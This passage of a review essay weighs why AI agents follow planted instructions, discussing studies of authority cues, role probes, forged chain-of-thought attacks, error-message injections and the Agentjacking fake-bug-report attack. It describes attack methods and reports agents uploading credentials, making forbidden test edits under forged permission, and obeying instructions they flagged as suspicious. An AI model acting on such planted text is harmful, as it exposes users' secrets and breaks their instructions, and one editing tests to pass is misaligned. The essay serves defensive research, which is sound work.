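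Another result points away from social pressure. The same attack succeeded in 25.0% of scenarios against an older model, GLM-5.1, and in 67.9% against its newer relative. Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer model carries out steps more readily and checks them less. If so, its higher rate does not necessarily reflect greater deference to authority.

### An appeal to an earlier agreement

Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested single cues with matched pairs of messages on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The model prepared a factual brief with help from other agents. One of them was hostile and asked it to release the brief outside the organization, which the user had not approved.

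In the authority test, the hostile agent made the same request with and without claiming an official role. The claim made no difference, but the test could not have detected one. In one set of 60 pairs, the model never marked an unsupported fact as verified in either version. In another, it requested the unapproved release every time in both versions. Tasks on which the model complied only some of the time might have revealed an effect.

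The model had agreed earlier to help prepare the brief. When the hostile agent appealed to this commitment as a reason to go ahead, the rate of unauthorized requests rose from 43.3% to 96.7%. The answer changed in 32 of the 60 pairs, always toward the unauthorized request. Commitment was also the strongest principle in the PNAS study, which used a quite different experiment.

However, the comparison is flawed because the appeal replaced an instruction to review the proposal on its merits. Some of the increase may come from removing that instruction.

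Boots also ran a version with no earlier agreement, and the model made the unauthorized request in all 60 cases. In people, agreeing to something small usually makes them more likely to agree to something larger, but the model made fewer unauthorized requests after an earlier agreement, unless the hostile agent brought that agreement up. This may be because the model had agreed, among other things, to mark facts as verified only when records supported them. Boots does not claim that the pattern comes from a human psychological process.

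### Where models and people part ways

If models absorbed all human responses to persuasion, techniques that the PNAS study did not test should work on them too. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested one of the best-documented techniques, introduced by Cialdini and colleagues in 1975. A person asks for too much, gets a refusal and then asks for something smaller. In Cialdini's field experiment on people, this raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50.0%.

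Jordan tried the technique on nine models, asking each for a negative opinion about a type of institution. It raised Claude Opus 5's compliance from 29.3% to 65.8%, much as it does in people, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 15.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 23. Of the three models also tested in the PNAS study, it lowered compliance in Claude Haiku 4.5 and had no clear effect on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash. So the models that responded to all seven principles in the PNAS study did not respond to this technique as people typically do.

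This doesn't refute the parahuman thesis, because the technique is unreliable in people too. Later studies found a much smaller average effect, and an outrageous first request can make people less willing to agree to the second. Jordan's large requests, which were to insult anyone who disagreed, were fairly outrageous, but that can't explain why identical requests had opposite effects on different models. Jordan concludes that human techniques carry over to language models "one model family at a time".

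In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) compared models with auditors, whose behavior under pressure researchers have studied for decades. A model playing a senior associate estimated a figure in a company's accounts. Someone then told it, without new evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. Wang tested twelve combinations of model and reasoning level, and the models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

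| Source of the pressure | Human auditors in earlier studies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A superior in the firm | Yield | Average estimate moved in 9 of 12 settings |
| A colleague of equal rank | No significant effect in the classic experiment | Moved in 7 of 12 |
| The client | Yield, up to a limit | Mostly did not yield |
| A hint of promotion or a job | Traditionally expected to yield more | Yielded less |

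Both groups defer to a superior, which supports the parahuman thesis, but they differ on almost everything else. A reviewer from another firm, who did not outrank the associate, changed the average estimate in seven settings. The evidence for a colleague's effect is weaker than it appears in the table, because only three settings remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

When the client's finance chief pushed for the company's own figure, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates. When the superior or the client hinted at a career reward, the models often called it a threat to independence. They behaved more as an auditing handbook prescribes than as auditors do. Models learn both from text about what people do and from text about what they ought to do. The parahuman thesis still needs a way to predict which kind of text will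 influence a model's behavior more.

### From the user's message to tool output

Every request in the PNAS study came from the user. AI companies train models to do what users ask, within limits, so the model had to decide whether to refuse someone whose requests it should normally follow. A planted instruction is different because its author has no right to give orders, so the model should ignore it even when the requested action is harmless, like adding a credit to a README.

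A model that yields to a flattering user might still ignore every command in a build log, and one that refuses all requests about regulated substances might run any command it finds in one. To learn whether the two weaknesses go together, researchers would have to move the same pair of prompts from the user's message into a tool result and compare the effect of the cue in both places, which Meincke and colleagues did not do.

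*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reports a small experiment on coding agents. The agents had to repair software whose tests they could not pass honestly, and they were instructed not to edit the tests. Some then received a forged message claiming that someone in charge had authorized the edit, though the message ranked below their instructions. Others learned that another agent had already edited the tests.

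Claude Fable 5.1 never edited the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the other agent's example, but with the forged permission and a full set of editing tools, it made the forbidden edit in two of seven runs. With a more restricted set of tools, it made none. Gemini 3.8 Flash made one such edit, under different instructions, and undid it on the next turn. A claim of authority can therefore influence a coding agent, but seven runs give only a very rough idea of how often. A claim of permission also goes beyond an official tone, because it directly contradicts the rule blocking the agent.

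A model may be more likely to obey an instruction in tool output if it sounds official. This could be because people in its training text defer to officials, or because official wording makes a log line sound like a system message and so causes role confusion. Both explanations predict this effect, so observing it wouldn't distinguish between them.

The PNAS authority prompts make the same request in the name of either a scientist or a stranger. Neither version sounds more like a system message, so role confusion can't easily explain the 10-point difference between them, and deference to authority is the more likely explanation. If changing the name in the same way inside a build log had a similar effect, that would be good evidence that coding agents defer to authority itself.

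## Second view: agents mistake who is speaking

A planted instruction could also work without any social pressure, through role confusion. If a line in a build log sounds like a user's request, the model may give that line the obedience it was trained to give only to users. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that prompt injection works because of this mistake.

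The mistake matters because the instruction hierarchy gives each role its own privileges. Reasoning models have another role for the chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. The model is supposed to build on that text without checking who wrote it, so an outsider who could pass off a sentence as the model's own reasoning would gain more than one who sounded like the user.

### Perceiving a role or memorizing attacks

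Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of passwords, and ignores the command. Ye and colleagues see two possible reasons. The model may correctly perceive the page's role as tool output, and so ignore any command in it, however worded. Or it may have memorized the attack, having learned in training that requests to upload password files are usually malicious.

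A test that uses familiar attacks can't show whether an agent resists them through memorization or role perception. A test with newly worded attacks can, because new wording defeats memorization but not role perception. Memorization also causes false alarms, since an agent that distrusts every upload request will distrust the user's genuine ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models rely on memorization, which would explain why models with near-perfect benchmark scores still fail against attackers who keep adapting.

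Besides recognizing who is speaking or matching a memorized pattern, an agent can refuse an instruction because the action does nothing for the user, as with the planted line in the running club's build log. So even strong evidence that models perceive roles badly would not prove that memorized patterns are their only protection.

### How a role probe works

To find out which role a model assigns to a piece of text, Ye and colleagues built a measuring tool called a role probe. It reads the model's hidden states. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and revises that list at every one of its layers. They made the probe in four steps:

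1. Take 250 passages of ordinary web text that contain no conversation.
2. Copy each passage five times, and wrap each copy in the label of a different role: system, user, chain of thought, assistant or tool.
3. Run all the copies through the model and record the hidden state of every token at a chosen layer, leaving out the tokens of the labels themselves.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell, from a token's hidden state alone, which label surrounded it.

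The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state for each role, then converts the sums into probabilities that add up to one. For a token t with hidden state h_t, the score for the user role is

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t) = exp(w_user · h_t + b_user) / Σ_r exp(w_r · h_t + b_r)

Here r runs over the roles, and the weights w and constants b come from the training in step 4. Toolness, Systemness and CoTness (the score for chain of thought) work the same way. A sentence's score is the average over its tokens. It measures how the model represents the sentence, so a Userness of 80% does not mean an 80% chance that the model will obey.

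The identical text is the important part of the design. In real conversations, text with a user label also sounds like a user, so a classifier could get the right answer from the wording. When all five copies have the same words, the classifier can learn only the effect of the label.

### Style against label

Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% CoTness with the correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. When they put the entire conversation inside a user label, the reasoning still scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The probe had learned only the effect of labels, yet it responded to style, so labels and style must change this model's hidden state in overlapping ways.

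Text that sounds like a user but has a tool label is the closest case to a planted instruction. Ye and colleagues scored the users' messages from 200 real conversations in four models, under both the user label and the tool label.

| Model | Userness with user label | Userness with tool label | Toolness with tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
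| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness fell by 3 to 12 percentage points in the third column, whereas it would have fallen to about zero if the label determined it.

These were whole messages from real users, though, and a planted instruction is often only a line or two inside other text. When Ye and colleagues hid commands in web pages that an agent fetched, the commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. That is still a serious confusion, but the gap between the two scores is much smaller than it was for whole messages.

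Position is a cue as well as style, and in gpt-oss-20b it is the main influence on Systemness. Text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% without any label, while a correctly labeled system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. Logs appear well after the start of an agent's input, so official wording probably would not be enough to make this model mistake a log line for a system message, although Ye and colleagues did not test official-sounding log lines.

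### Forged reasoning

To show that the confusion affects behavior, Ye and colleagues devised an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. A second model writes a short passage in the target's reasoning style, concluding that a forbidden request is allowed, and the attacker sends the passage with the request. Without the forged passage, the six OpenAI models they tested complied with 0–4% of 313 harmful requests. Adding it raised compliance to 17–52% for the three GPT-5 models and to more than 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models.

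The quality of the argument in the forged passages evidently made little difference to their success. Ye and colleagues tested this by replacing the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%.

They then did the reverse, keeping the argument and removing the style. The second model rewrote each passage in ordinary prose with the same content, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A more detailed breakdown on gpt-oss-20b changed one feature of the style at a time:

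| Change to the forged passage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 58% |
| Replace one characteristic two-word phrase | 42% |
| Turn clipped fragments into full sentences | 26% |
| Rewrite completely in ordinary prose | 10% |

Social pressure can't easily explain this pattern. Someone who defers to a rule should do so whether it is written in full sentences or fragments, and wearing a green shirt gives no one the authority to approve a request. Still, rewriting a passage changes its length, emphasis and clarity along with its style, so the 51-point drop doesn't measure role confusion alone. Both experiments also used requests typed by a user, so they test what a user can get a model to do, but not whether it obeys instructions in tool output.

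Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a command line and asked it to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of credentials. The command alone succeeded in 26% of runs on gpt-oss-20b and in 0–2% on the other models. With forged reasoning added, it succeeded in 56–70%. In one published run, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and the agent began by noting that it shouldn't upload secrets, but it still uploaded them.

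### A thousand runs with one command

Most planted instructions don't include forged reasoning, so plain commands are the more important test for coding agents. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 short wrappers for a single fixed command. Some wrappers attributed the text to the user, others attributed it to a tool or the assistant, and some gave no source. In each of 1,000 runs, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarized a Wikipedia article with one of the wrapped commands hidden inside it.

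The same command had different Userness depending on its wrapper. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group of runs with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Wrappers that claimed to quote the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Stating that text comes from the user is apparently enough to make this model represent it as the user's.

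To check whether those wrappers were just better attacks for some other reason, Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that held the declared role constant. Their coefficient implies that each 10-point rise in Userness still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, with an approximate 95% range of 1.4 to 2.4. But among commands with equal Userness, those declared as user text had about 4.4 times the odds of success of those declared as tool output. Either the probe measures role perception imprecisely, or the wrappers also work in some way unrelated to role perception.

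All 1,000 runs used the one model that had often obeyed the plain command in the earlier test. The other models almost never obeyed it, so they would have produced very few successes to predict.

### Is the probe reading a cause?

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, repeated the forged-reasoning experiments on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and got results in the same direction. Mogford then changed the model's internal state while leaving the text alone, to see whether the role score was a cause or only a symptom. The post compares this to a thermometer, which can predict who is ill even though cooling it doesn't make them better.

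Mogford first tried steering, adding a chosen direction to the model's hidden states as it runs. Pushing them toward "reasoning" changed the probe's score but hardly changed behavior. But a direction built to change compliance didn't work either, so the method was too weak to settle the question. Mogford then replaced the hidden states of the forged passages with those of the plain-prose versions. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size lowered it just as much.

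Mogford also found, without relying on these interventions, that among passages written in the same style, CoTness no longer predicted which would succeed. If role confusion were the whole mechanism, we would expect some relationship to remain, but 16 requests are too few to detect a modest one.

Ye, who posts as charlescye, replied that the paper claims only that role confusion causes obedience, not that the direction found by the probe does. The argument uses a method from economics, where researchers who can't control a cause directly look for something outside it that shifts it. In the thousand runs, the wrapper shifted the perceived role while the command stayed fixed. Any rival cause would have to vary with real role labels, respond to false declarations and affect compliance. Ye argues that any such cause is role perception or a component of it. Ye accepts that the experiments on forged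 reasoning are harder to interpret, because rewriting changes so much at once.

That argument assumes that the wrappers affect compliance only through the perceived role, which is doubtful. A wrapper that imitates the start of a new message also sets the command apart from the article around it, which may make a response more likely. The leftover effect of the declared role in the regression suggests too that perceived role is not the only influence. However, steering can work on plain commands if the direction is chosen differently. In small informal tests on gpt-oss-20b, moving the hidden states along the average difference between a command declared as user text and the same command declared as tool text raised or lowered the success rate. The evidence that perceived role causally affects compliance is therefore fairly good for plain commands in this one model. It is much weaker for forged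 reasoning, which produced the most striking results.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted role probe on two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They measured how well it separated 2,000 attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

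| Signal | Qwen: attacks that succeeded | Qwen: attacks that failed | Gemma: attacks that succeeded | Gemma: attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe (Systemness) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The role score was higher for attacks that worked, as the theory predicts, though on Gemma the difference was slight. Attention, which governs how much each part of the input contributes to what the model produces next, better predicted which attacks worked. This is unsurprising, since a model has to draw on an instruction to follow it, whatever its reason. Gupta and Tembey also departed from the original test by measuring Systemness instead of Userness and by placing the untrusted text inside the user's message, where there was no tool label for the model to override.

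### Editing the model's internal state

In three other studies from 2026, researchers changed models' internal states during an attack. Most of the experiments use activation patching, which copies all or part of a hidden state from one run into another and lets the model continue. If the model's behavior changes, the copied state can influence that behavior.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B. They first used pairs of prompts containing the same command, either as a task to carry out or as part of a note to summarize. A probe distinguished the two with a score of 0.92 on the scale just described, even when the researchers reversed the formatting cues it had seen in training. The result was the same for Llama-3.1-8B. So even small models represent the difference between an instruction and data, at least when nobody disguises one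 as the other.

They then took runs in which the user asked for the weather and runs in which the user asked for a calculation, and swapped only the component of the hidden state that lay along the instruction–data direction. In late layers, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of cases, while swapping everything except that component changed it in 4–7%. In earlier layers, swapping the component never changed the choice. The late-layer result is weaker evidence for role confusion than it appears, because both requests came from the user and so did not differ in authority. It shows that the direction influences which tool the model picks, but not that it determines whom the model obeys.

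Attacks on agents are a better test, and Yu and colleagues ran them in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. In tasks on the messaging service Slack, attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time. Pushing the hidden state away from "instruction" along the instruction–data direction left the rate about the same. Using a direction computed from the difference between hijacked runs and runs that resisted lowered it to 21.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate started at 32.5% and fell to 31.6% with the instruction–data direction and 19.5% with the other.

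One role-based edit did help. It used a direction learned from instructions and data inside simulated tool outputs, and it cut attack success in that setting from 85% to 15%, but it barely affected attacks through Slack or an agent's stored memory. This counts against a simple version of the theory, in which a model has a single internal signal for "this is an instruction" that every attack switches on. The model may represent the distinction between instructions and data differently in each setting, or the directions may have picked up features of the setting along with the role.

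In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: three from the Qwen family, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. The models played a company's customer-service assistant and received user messages designed to make them abandon that job. When a model complied, the researchers replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. In their main tests, this reversed 77–92% of compliance, but only when done in late layers. A classifier could detect the attack from the first layer onward.

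The effect shrank or disappeared in conditions closer to a coding agent's work. The important figure in each row below is the gap between the two columns, because a large random change can also disrupt an attack.

| Setting | Compliance reversed | Reversed by a random change of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Attack texts from a public benchmark, typed by the user | 70% | 13% |
| Attacks with more varied wording, typed by the user | 12% | 1% |
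| Attacks inside retrieved documents | 43% | 43% |
| Agent runs with attacks in tool output | 28% | 31% |
| A model that uses only part of its network for each token | 6% | 4% |

For attacks inside documents, Wen and colleagues attribute the poor result to the average they used, which mixed 300 different topics. On a smaller set of such attacks, an average taken from direct attacks reversed 95% of compliance. They have no similar fix for the agent runs. They suggest an agent's decision forms over many generated tokens, so editing one token can't undo it.

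The third study, *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), blocked Qwen3.5-27B from attending to the planted text in one band of layers at a time. It used 90 AgentDojo cases, in 28 of which the attack had succeeded without blocking. Blocking attention in layers 31 to 47 stopped nine of those 28 attacks, while the other 19 still succeeded. Blocking a band of earlier layers stopped four, and a band of later layers three. With so few cases, the difference could be partly chance.

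These interventions show where in a model's processing a planted instruction can be stopped, but they reveal less about why the model follows it. An agent would need to attend to the planted text and turn it into an action late in the network whether it deferred to authority, mistook the log for the user or had learned to act on errors.

### Noticing an attack and obeying it anyway

A model that has mistaken a planted instruction for the user's should not also recognize it as a threat. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when an agent had just read a planted instruction, regardless of whether it then complied. Gupta and Tembey report on 634 Qwen3-8B turns in which the agent had read one and the probe had detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but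 took no defensive action.

Ye and colleagues could answer that the model recognized dangerous content without perceiving where it came from, just as a person can worry about an order they believe came from their boss. This answer is reasonable but weakens the explanation. If the model already has grounds to refuse and doesn't act on them, correcting its perception of roles may not make it refuse. The early detection that Wen and colleagues report doesn't settle the question, since a classifier can spot an attack by its stock phrases without information about roles.

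It is also unclear how far these results extend to the strongest agents. Probing and patching require access to a model's hidden states, and companies do not give outsiders that access for their leading commercial models. The largest model that Ye and colleagues probed has about 120 billion parameters, and the models in the three intervention studies have 32 billion or fewer. Ye suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models rely less on roles in general, including the role of their own chain of thought. If so, role confusion may matter less in the most heavily trained agents. Ye considers this a bad tradeoff, because a model that does not reliably act on its written reasoning is harder to monitor.

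### Why obey something that sounds like a tool?

Error messages are the hardest case for this view to explain. An error in a build log is labeled as tool output and reads like it, so the agent has little reason to mistake it for the user's words. In the thousand runs, wrappers that presented the command as tool output gave it some of the lowest Userness scores and made it less likely to succeed. Role confusion therefore seems to predict that disguising an instruction as an error message would weaken it.

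One possible reply is that a message's style can change partway through. The probe scores every token separately, and a line can begin like compiler output and end like a colleague's request. Another is that error messages may resemble the model's own reasoning more than they resemble a user's messages. Clipped, fragmentary sentences contributed most to the success of forged reasoning, and they are common in logs. If an agent represented a terse diagnosis as its own conclusion, it might immediately apply the remedy. Ye and colleagues did not measure the CoTness of error messages, but they could easily do so with their probes.

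Even an agent that perceived roles perfectly would not be fully protected, because a build log contains text from many writers under one tool label. An agent that correctly recognized every line of the running club's log as tool output would still have to decide which lines to act on.

An experiment could separate the explanations by giving an agent the same instruction twice, once worded as a user's request and once as an error, and recording its compliance and its role scores. If the agent obeyed the error while representing it as tool output, it would have identified the speaker correctly, and its compliance would have to come from what it has learned to do when a tool reports a failure.

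## Third view: agents are trained to act on errors

Training rewards agents for getting past errors that block their tasks. If an error message offers a remedy, carrying it out looks like the next step of the job, so an agent could obey an instruction planted there without deferring to anyone or mistaking who wrote it. Such training would give error messages their implicit authority.

### How training could create the habit

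Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many programming tasks, an automatic check such as a set of tests scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nearly every long attempt runs into errors. An agent that gives up at the first error fails the check, while one that reads the message and applies the suggested fix often passes.

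The fixes suggested in those messages are usually genuine, so the agent gets plenty of practice applying them. It gets very little practice questioning them unless the company adds attacks to the training tasks.

In the running club's build log, the request for a credit should therefore succeed more often if it is presented as the fix for the broken build. An impressive signature should make little difference, and an agent that can finish the job another way should have less reason to apply the fix. People seem to have a similar habit of acting on errors, which criminals exploit in ClickFix attacks by showing them fake ones.

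### Planted instructions in successful and failed results

Patel and Pai (2026) set out to test implicit authority directly in *VATS*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They propose that an error puts a model into a "corrective reasoning mode", in which it looks for a way to recover instead of judging whether the text is safe. They also draw on the social-pressure view, arguing that models favor text framed as official.

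The agent in Patel and Pai's main tests had five tools, for searching code, sending email, reading files, posting data to the web and logging in. A neutral system prompt let it decide how to respond to a failed call, such as by retrying, trying something else or asking the user. The attacker controlled only the search tool. The planted instruction was to email information from the user's workspace to an outside address, and Patel and Pai counted the model as complying if it did so or agreed to. Over 80% of responses contained real tool calls, and another language model judged the rest.

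For comparison, they wrote three texts that placed the instruction in a successful search result. The first error version instead reported that a login had expired, and presented the email as something to do before retrying. Software then produced further error versions by changing one feature at a time:

- the type of error;
- the way the message framed the instruction;
- the markers of authority, such as reference numbers and department names;
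- the position of the instruction in the message;
- the use of names specific to MCP;
- the urgency;
- the wording, with everything else kept the same.

After each round, the three most successful versions became the starting points for the next.

| Model | Complied in successful results | Complied with the first error version | Complied across all error versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0 of 3 | Yes | 26 of 39 |
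| Qwen3-Coder | 2 of 3 | No | 26 of 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 3 | Yes | 11 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 3 | No | 9 of 39 |

Average compliance was 16.7% when the instruction came in a successful result and 50% when it came in the first error version. After one round of changes, every model had complied with at least one error version, which Patel and Pai report as a best result of 100%.

Some models also followed instructions that they flagged as suspicious. GPT-5.5 did so in four of the nine cases in which it complied, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in one of eleven. The other two models never flagged an instruction they followed.

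When models complied, they abandoned the code search about 80% of the time, which is odd if they were applying a remedy so they could get back to work. But Patel and Pai scored individual responses, so they may have counted an agent as abandoning the search when it sent the email first and planned to retry the search afterwards. GLM-5.1 described that plan in one run.

### Why the threefold rise is weak evidence

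The 50% represents two of four models, each tested on one text, and the 16.7% represents two of twelve results. If errors made no difference and the sixteen results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this favorable to the hypothesis about a quarter of the time. Qwen3-Coder's rate also fell from 67% to 0%, contrary to the hypothesis.

The full set of error versions provides more data, but each model still has only three successful results for comparison. GPT-5.5 complied with 23% of the error versions. If it were just as likely to comply with instructions in successful results, there would still be a 46% chance of it refusing all three. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that chance is 38%. Qwen3-Coder complied at almost the same rate in both conditions. Only GLM-5.1's results are hard to explain by chance, since a model that complies two thirds of the time would refuse three times in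 a row only about 4% of the time.

Even the rates across all error versions are too high for a fair comparison, because each round built on the versions that had worked best, and Patel and Pai did not refine the texts in successful results in the same way. This difference affects the best result, 100%, the most. An attack that works one time in six has an 81% chance of working at least once in nine independent tries, so a similar search might well have found a successful-result text that worked on most of the models.

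The requests also differed slightly, although Patel and Pai describe them as identical. In their published example of a successful result, a note asks the agent to send the search results away for indexing. The error version asks for a list of the user's files and gives a different reason. These differences could explain some of the gap, so the gap does not measure the effect of the error alone.

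A better experiment would independently vary whether the tool fails and whether the planted instruction claims to fix the failure. If agents have learned in training to apply fixes, compliance should rise most when the tool fails and the instruction claims to fix it. Compliance should rise much less when a real error contains an irrelevant request.

### Instructions in the middle of an error

Patel and Pai's other main finding is that all four models complied when the instruction was placed between an explanation of the error and a harmless closing sentence. No other change in the first round worked on every model.

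| Change to the first error version | Models that complied |
|---|---|
| None | Gemini, GLM |
| A failed compliance check as the error | Gemini, GPT, Qwen |
| A rate limit as the error | Gemini, GLM, Qwen |
| Instruction framed as a way to restore access | GPT, GLM |
| Action described as already done | GLM, Qwen |
| Moderate authority markers | GLM, Qwen |
| Instruction in the middle | Gemini, GPT, GLM, Qwen |
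| Instruction at the start | GPT, GLM |
| Names specific to MCP | GLM |
| Medium urgency | GLM |

Patel and Pai conclude that position matters more than authority or urgency. A planted instruction in the middle of a message looks more like part of an ordinary recovery procedure, so this result fits the idea that agents follow what seems to be the next step. However, at least one of the nine changes could easily have worked on all four models by luck. If each model's successes had fallen at random among the changes, this would have happened a little more than half the time.

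Moving the instruction to the middle also required adding a sentence after it. In the published example, that sentence promises that the system will recover once the agent completes the step. This promise may have increased the models' compliance more than the instruction's position did.

Moderate authority markers worked on two models, the same number as the first version, and medium urgency worked on one. Neither result supports the idea that agents obey errors because of social pressure. But a failed compliance check, which worked on three models, also suggests an official rule. Patel and Pai classified it as a type of error, so their categories may understate the effect of authority.

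The framing result fits poorly with the training explanation. Explicitly presenting the instruction as a way to restore access should have made it more effective, but it worked on only two models, and GPT-5.5 flagged it while complying. The first version already implied that the email would help, though, so the change may have been too small to matter.

### What the models wrote before acting

In a separate test, Patel and Pai read the reasoning that GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before acting. They chose five planted texts that had already worked on at least one model and ran each three times per model as a structured error, with fields for the status and the message. They compared these runs with runs of the text without that structure.

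In 53% of the structured runs, GLM-5.1 described the instruction as a step it had to complete before continuing. It never did so in the comparison runs, and in some of those it called the instruction suspicious. This is the study's most direct sign that a model can treat a planted instruction as part of a procedure.

But the published reasoning from the comparison runs also mentions an error message, so the agent apparently learned of a failure in both conditions. If so, the test shows an effect of structured formatting, not of errors. An agent may take a message more seriously when it looks like the output of a working program.

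Gemini 3.1 Pro refused when it raised the possibility of an attack in its reasoning and complied when it treated the email as a requirement. Patel and Pai infer that the error format can stop the model from evaluating safety at all. But almost any attack that works only some of the time would probably produce the same pattern, with or without an error. Patel and Pai acknowledge that a distinct corrective reasoning mode "remains speculative" and would need evidence from inside the models.

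### Two coding tools that refused

Patel and Pai also tried the attack on two production coding tools, Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both refused every time and identified the instruction as an attempt to steal data. The same two models had complied with some error versions in the main tests, so the software around a model can evidently make a large difference to whether it complies.

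Patel and Pai give two reasons for the refusals. Both tools worked under project instruction files and had safeguards for commands that need the user's approval. They also had built-in code search tools, so when the attacker's search tool failed, they used another one and finished the task.

The training explanation predicts that an agent is less likely to follow a suggested remedy when it can easily get around the block. The agents' access to another search tool supports this explanation, and Patel and Pai suggest that the agents might not have resisted without that tool. But because Patel and Pai changed the safeguards, instructions and available tools all at once, the refusals don't show how much the other tool contributed. Running Codex again with its own search disabled would be a simple way to find out.

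### Why a tool's result can outweigh its description

If agents follow whatever looks like the next step, an instruction should work better in a tool's latest result than in text the agent read before starting work. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*. They compared instructions in a malicious tool's results with instructions in its description, the text used to explain the tool to the model. The coding tools they tested add that description to the system prompt, so it has much higher standing than tool output.

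In one version of the attack, only the tool's description contained a harmful command. In the other, the tool's result also contained the command and presented it as the unfinished part of a setup procedure. The user had asked only for a maze game. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, six coding agents ran the command in 3 of 60 attempts in the first version and 55 of 60 in the second. Claude Code's count rose from 0 of 10 to 9 of 10.

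An agent that strictly followed the instruction hierarchy would give the description more weight than the result. The increase therefore suggests that what an agent has just learned about its task can matter more than the text's rank in that hierarchy. It also suggests that a message can have this effect without reporting an error, as long as it makes the task look unfinished.

The second version used both channels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the result's contribution. That would have required a version with an innocent description and the command only in the result. In a detailed example with the coding tool Cursor, the description introduced a two-step setup and declared the command safe, and the result then repeated both points. Xie and colleagues found that this repetition made the attack much more effective. With Grok 4, however, the coding tool Cline ran the command in six of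 ten attempts under the first version and in none under the second.

Newer models were sometimes easier to attack. Xie and colleagues tested four coding tools with both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. The attack through descriptions and results succeeded in 17 of 40 attempts with the older model and in all 40 with the newer one. The researchers attribute this to the newer model's greater ability to carry out complex tasks. A similar increase appeared between two GLM models in the study of websites that help before they attack. Both increases are consistent with training that makes agents more persistent, but the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5 also generally resisted the attack better than Claude Sonnet 4.

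In Claude Code, a small safety model correctly flagged the command as suspicious, but the warning was only advisory, and the main model ran the command anyway.

### Fake bug reports

In June 2026, the security company Tenet Security described a way to attack coding agents through ordinary debugging and called it Agentjacking. Tenet's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains how the company used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website that uses Sentry often includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. Anyone can copy the key and submit an invented crash.

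Tenet's fake reports contained a command in a section formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. The command did not run until a developer asked a coding agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues. The agent then retrieved the report through MCP and ran the command with the developer's access, which could expose passwords, access keys and private code.

Fixing errors was the agent's task here, whereas in the VATS tests an error interrupted the task. The developer had asked the agent to act on Sentry's reports, so following a suggested fix would normally be part of the job. But the agent wrongly treated that request as permission to run unfamiliar code from someone it could not identify.

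The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet hijacked Claude Code, Cursor and Codex with an 85% success rate in controlled tests. It does not give the number of attempts. Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on its fake errors, but accounts differ on what that number counts:

| Source | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tenet Security | Agents that acted on fake errors in controlled testing |
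| Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* | Real-world targets on which Tenet confirmed the attack |
| SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* | Companies whose AI assistants ran the test code |

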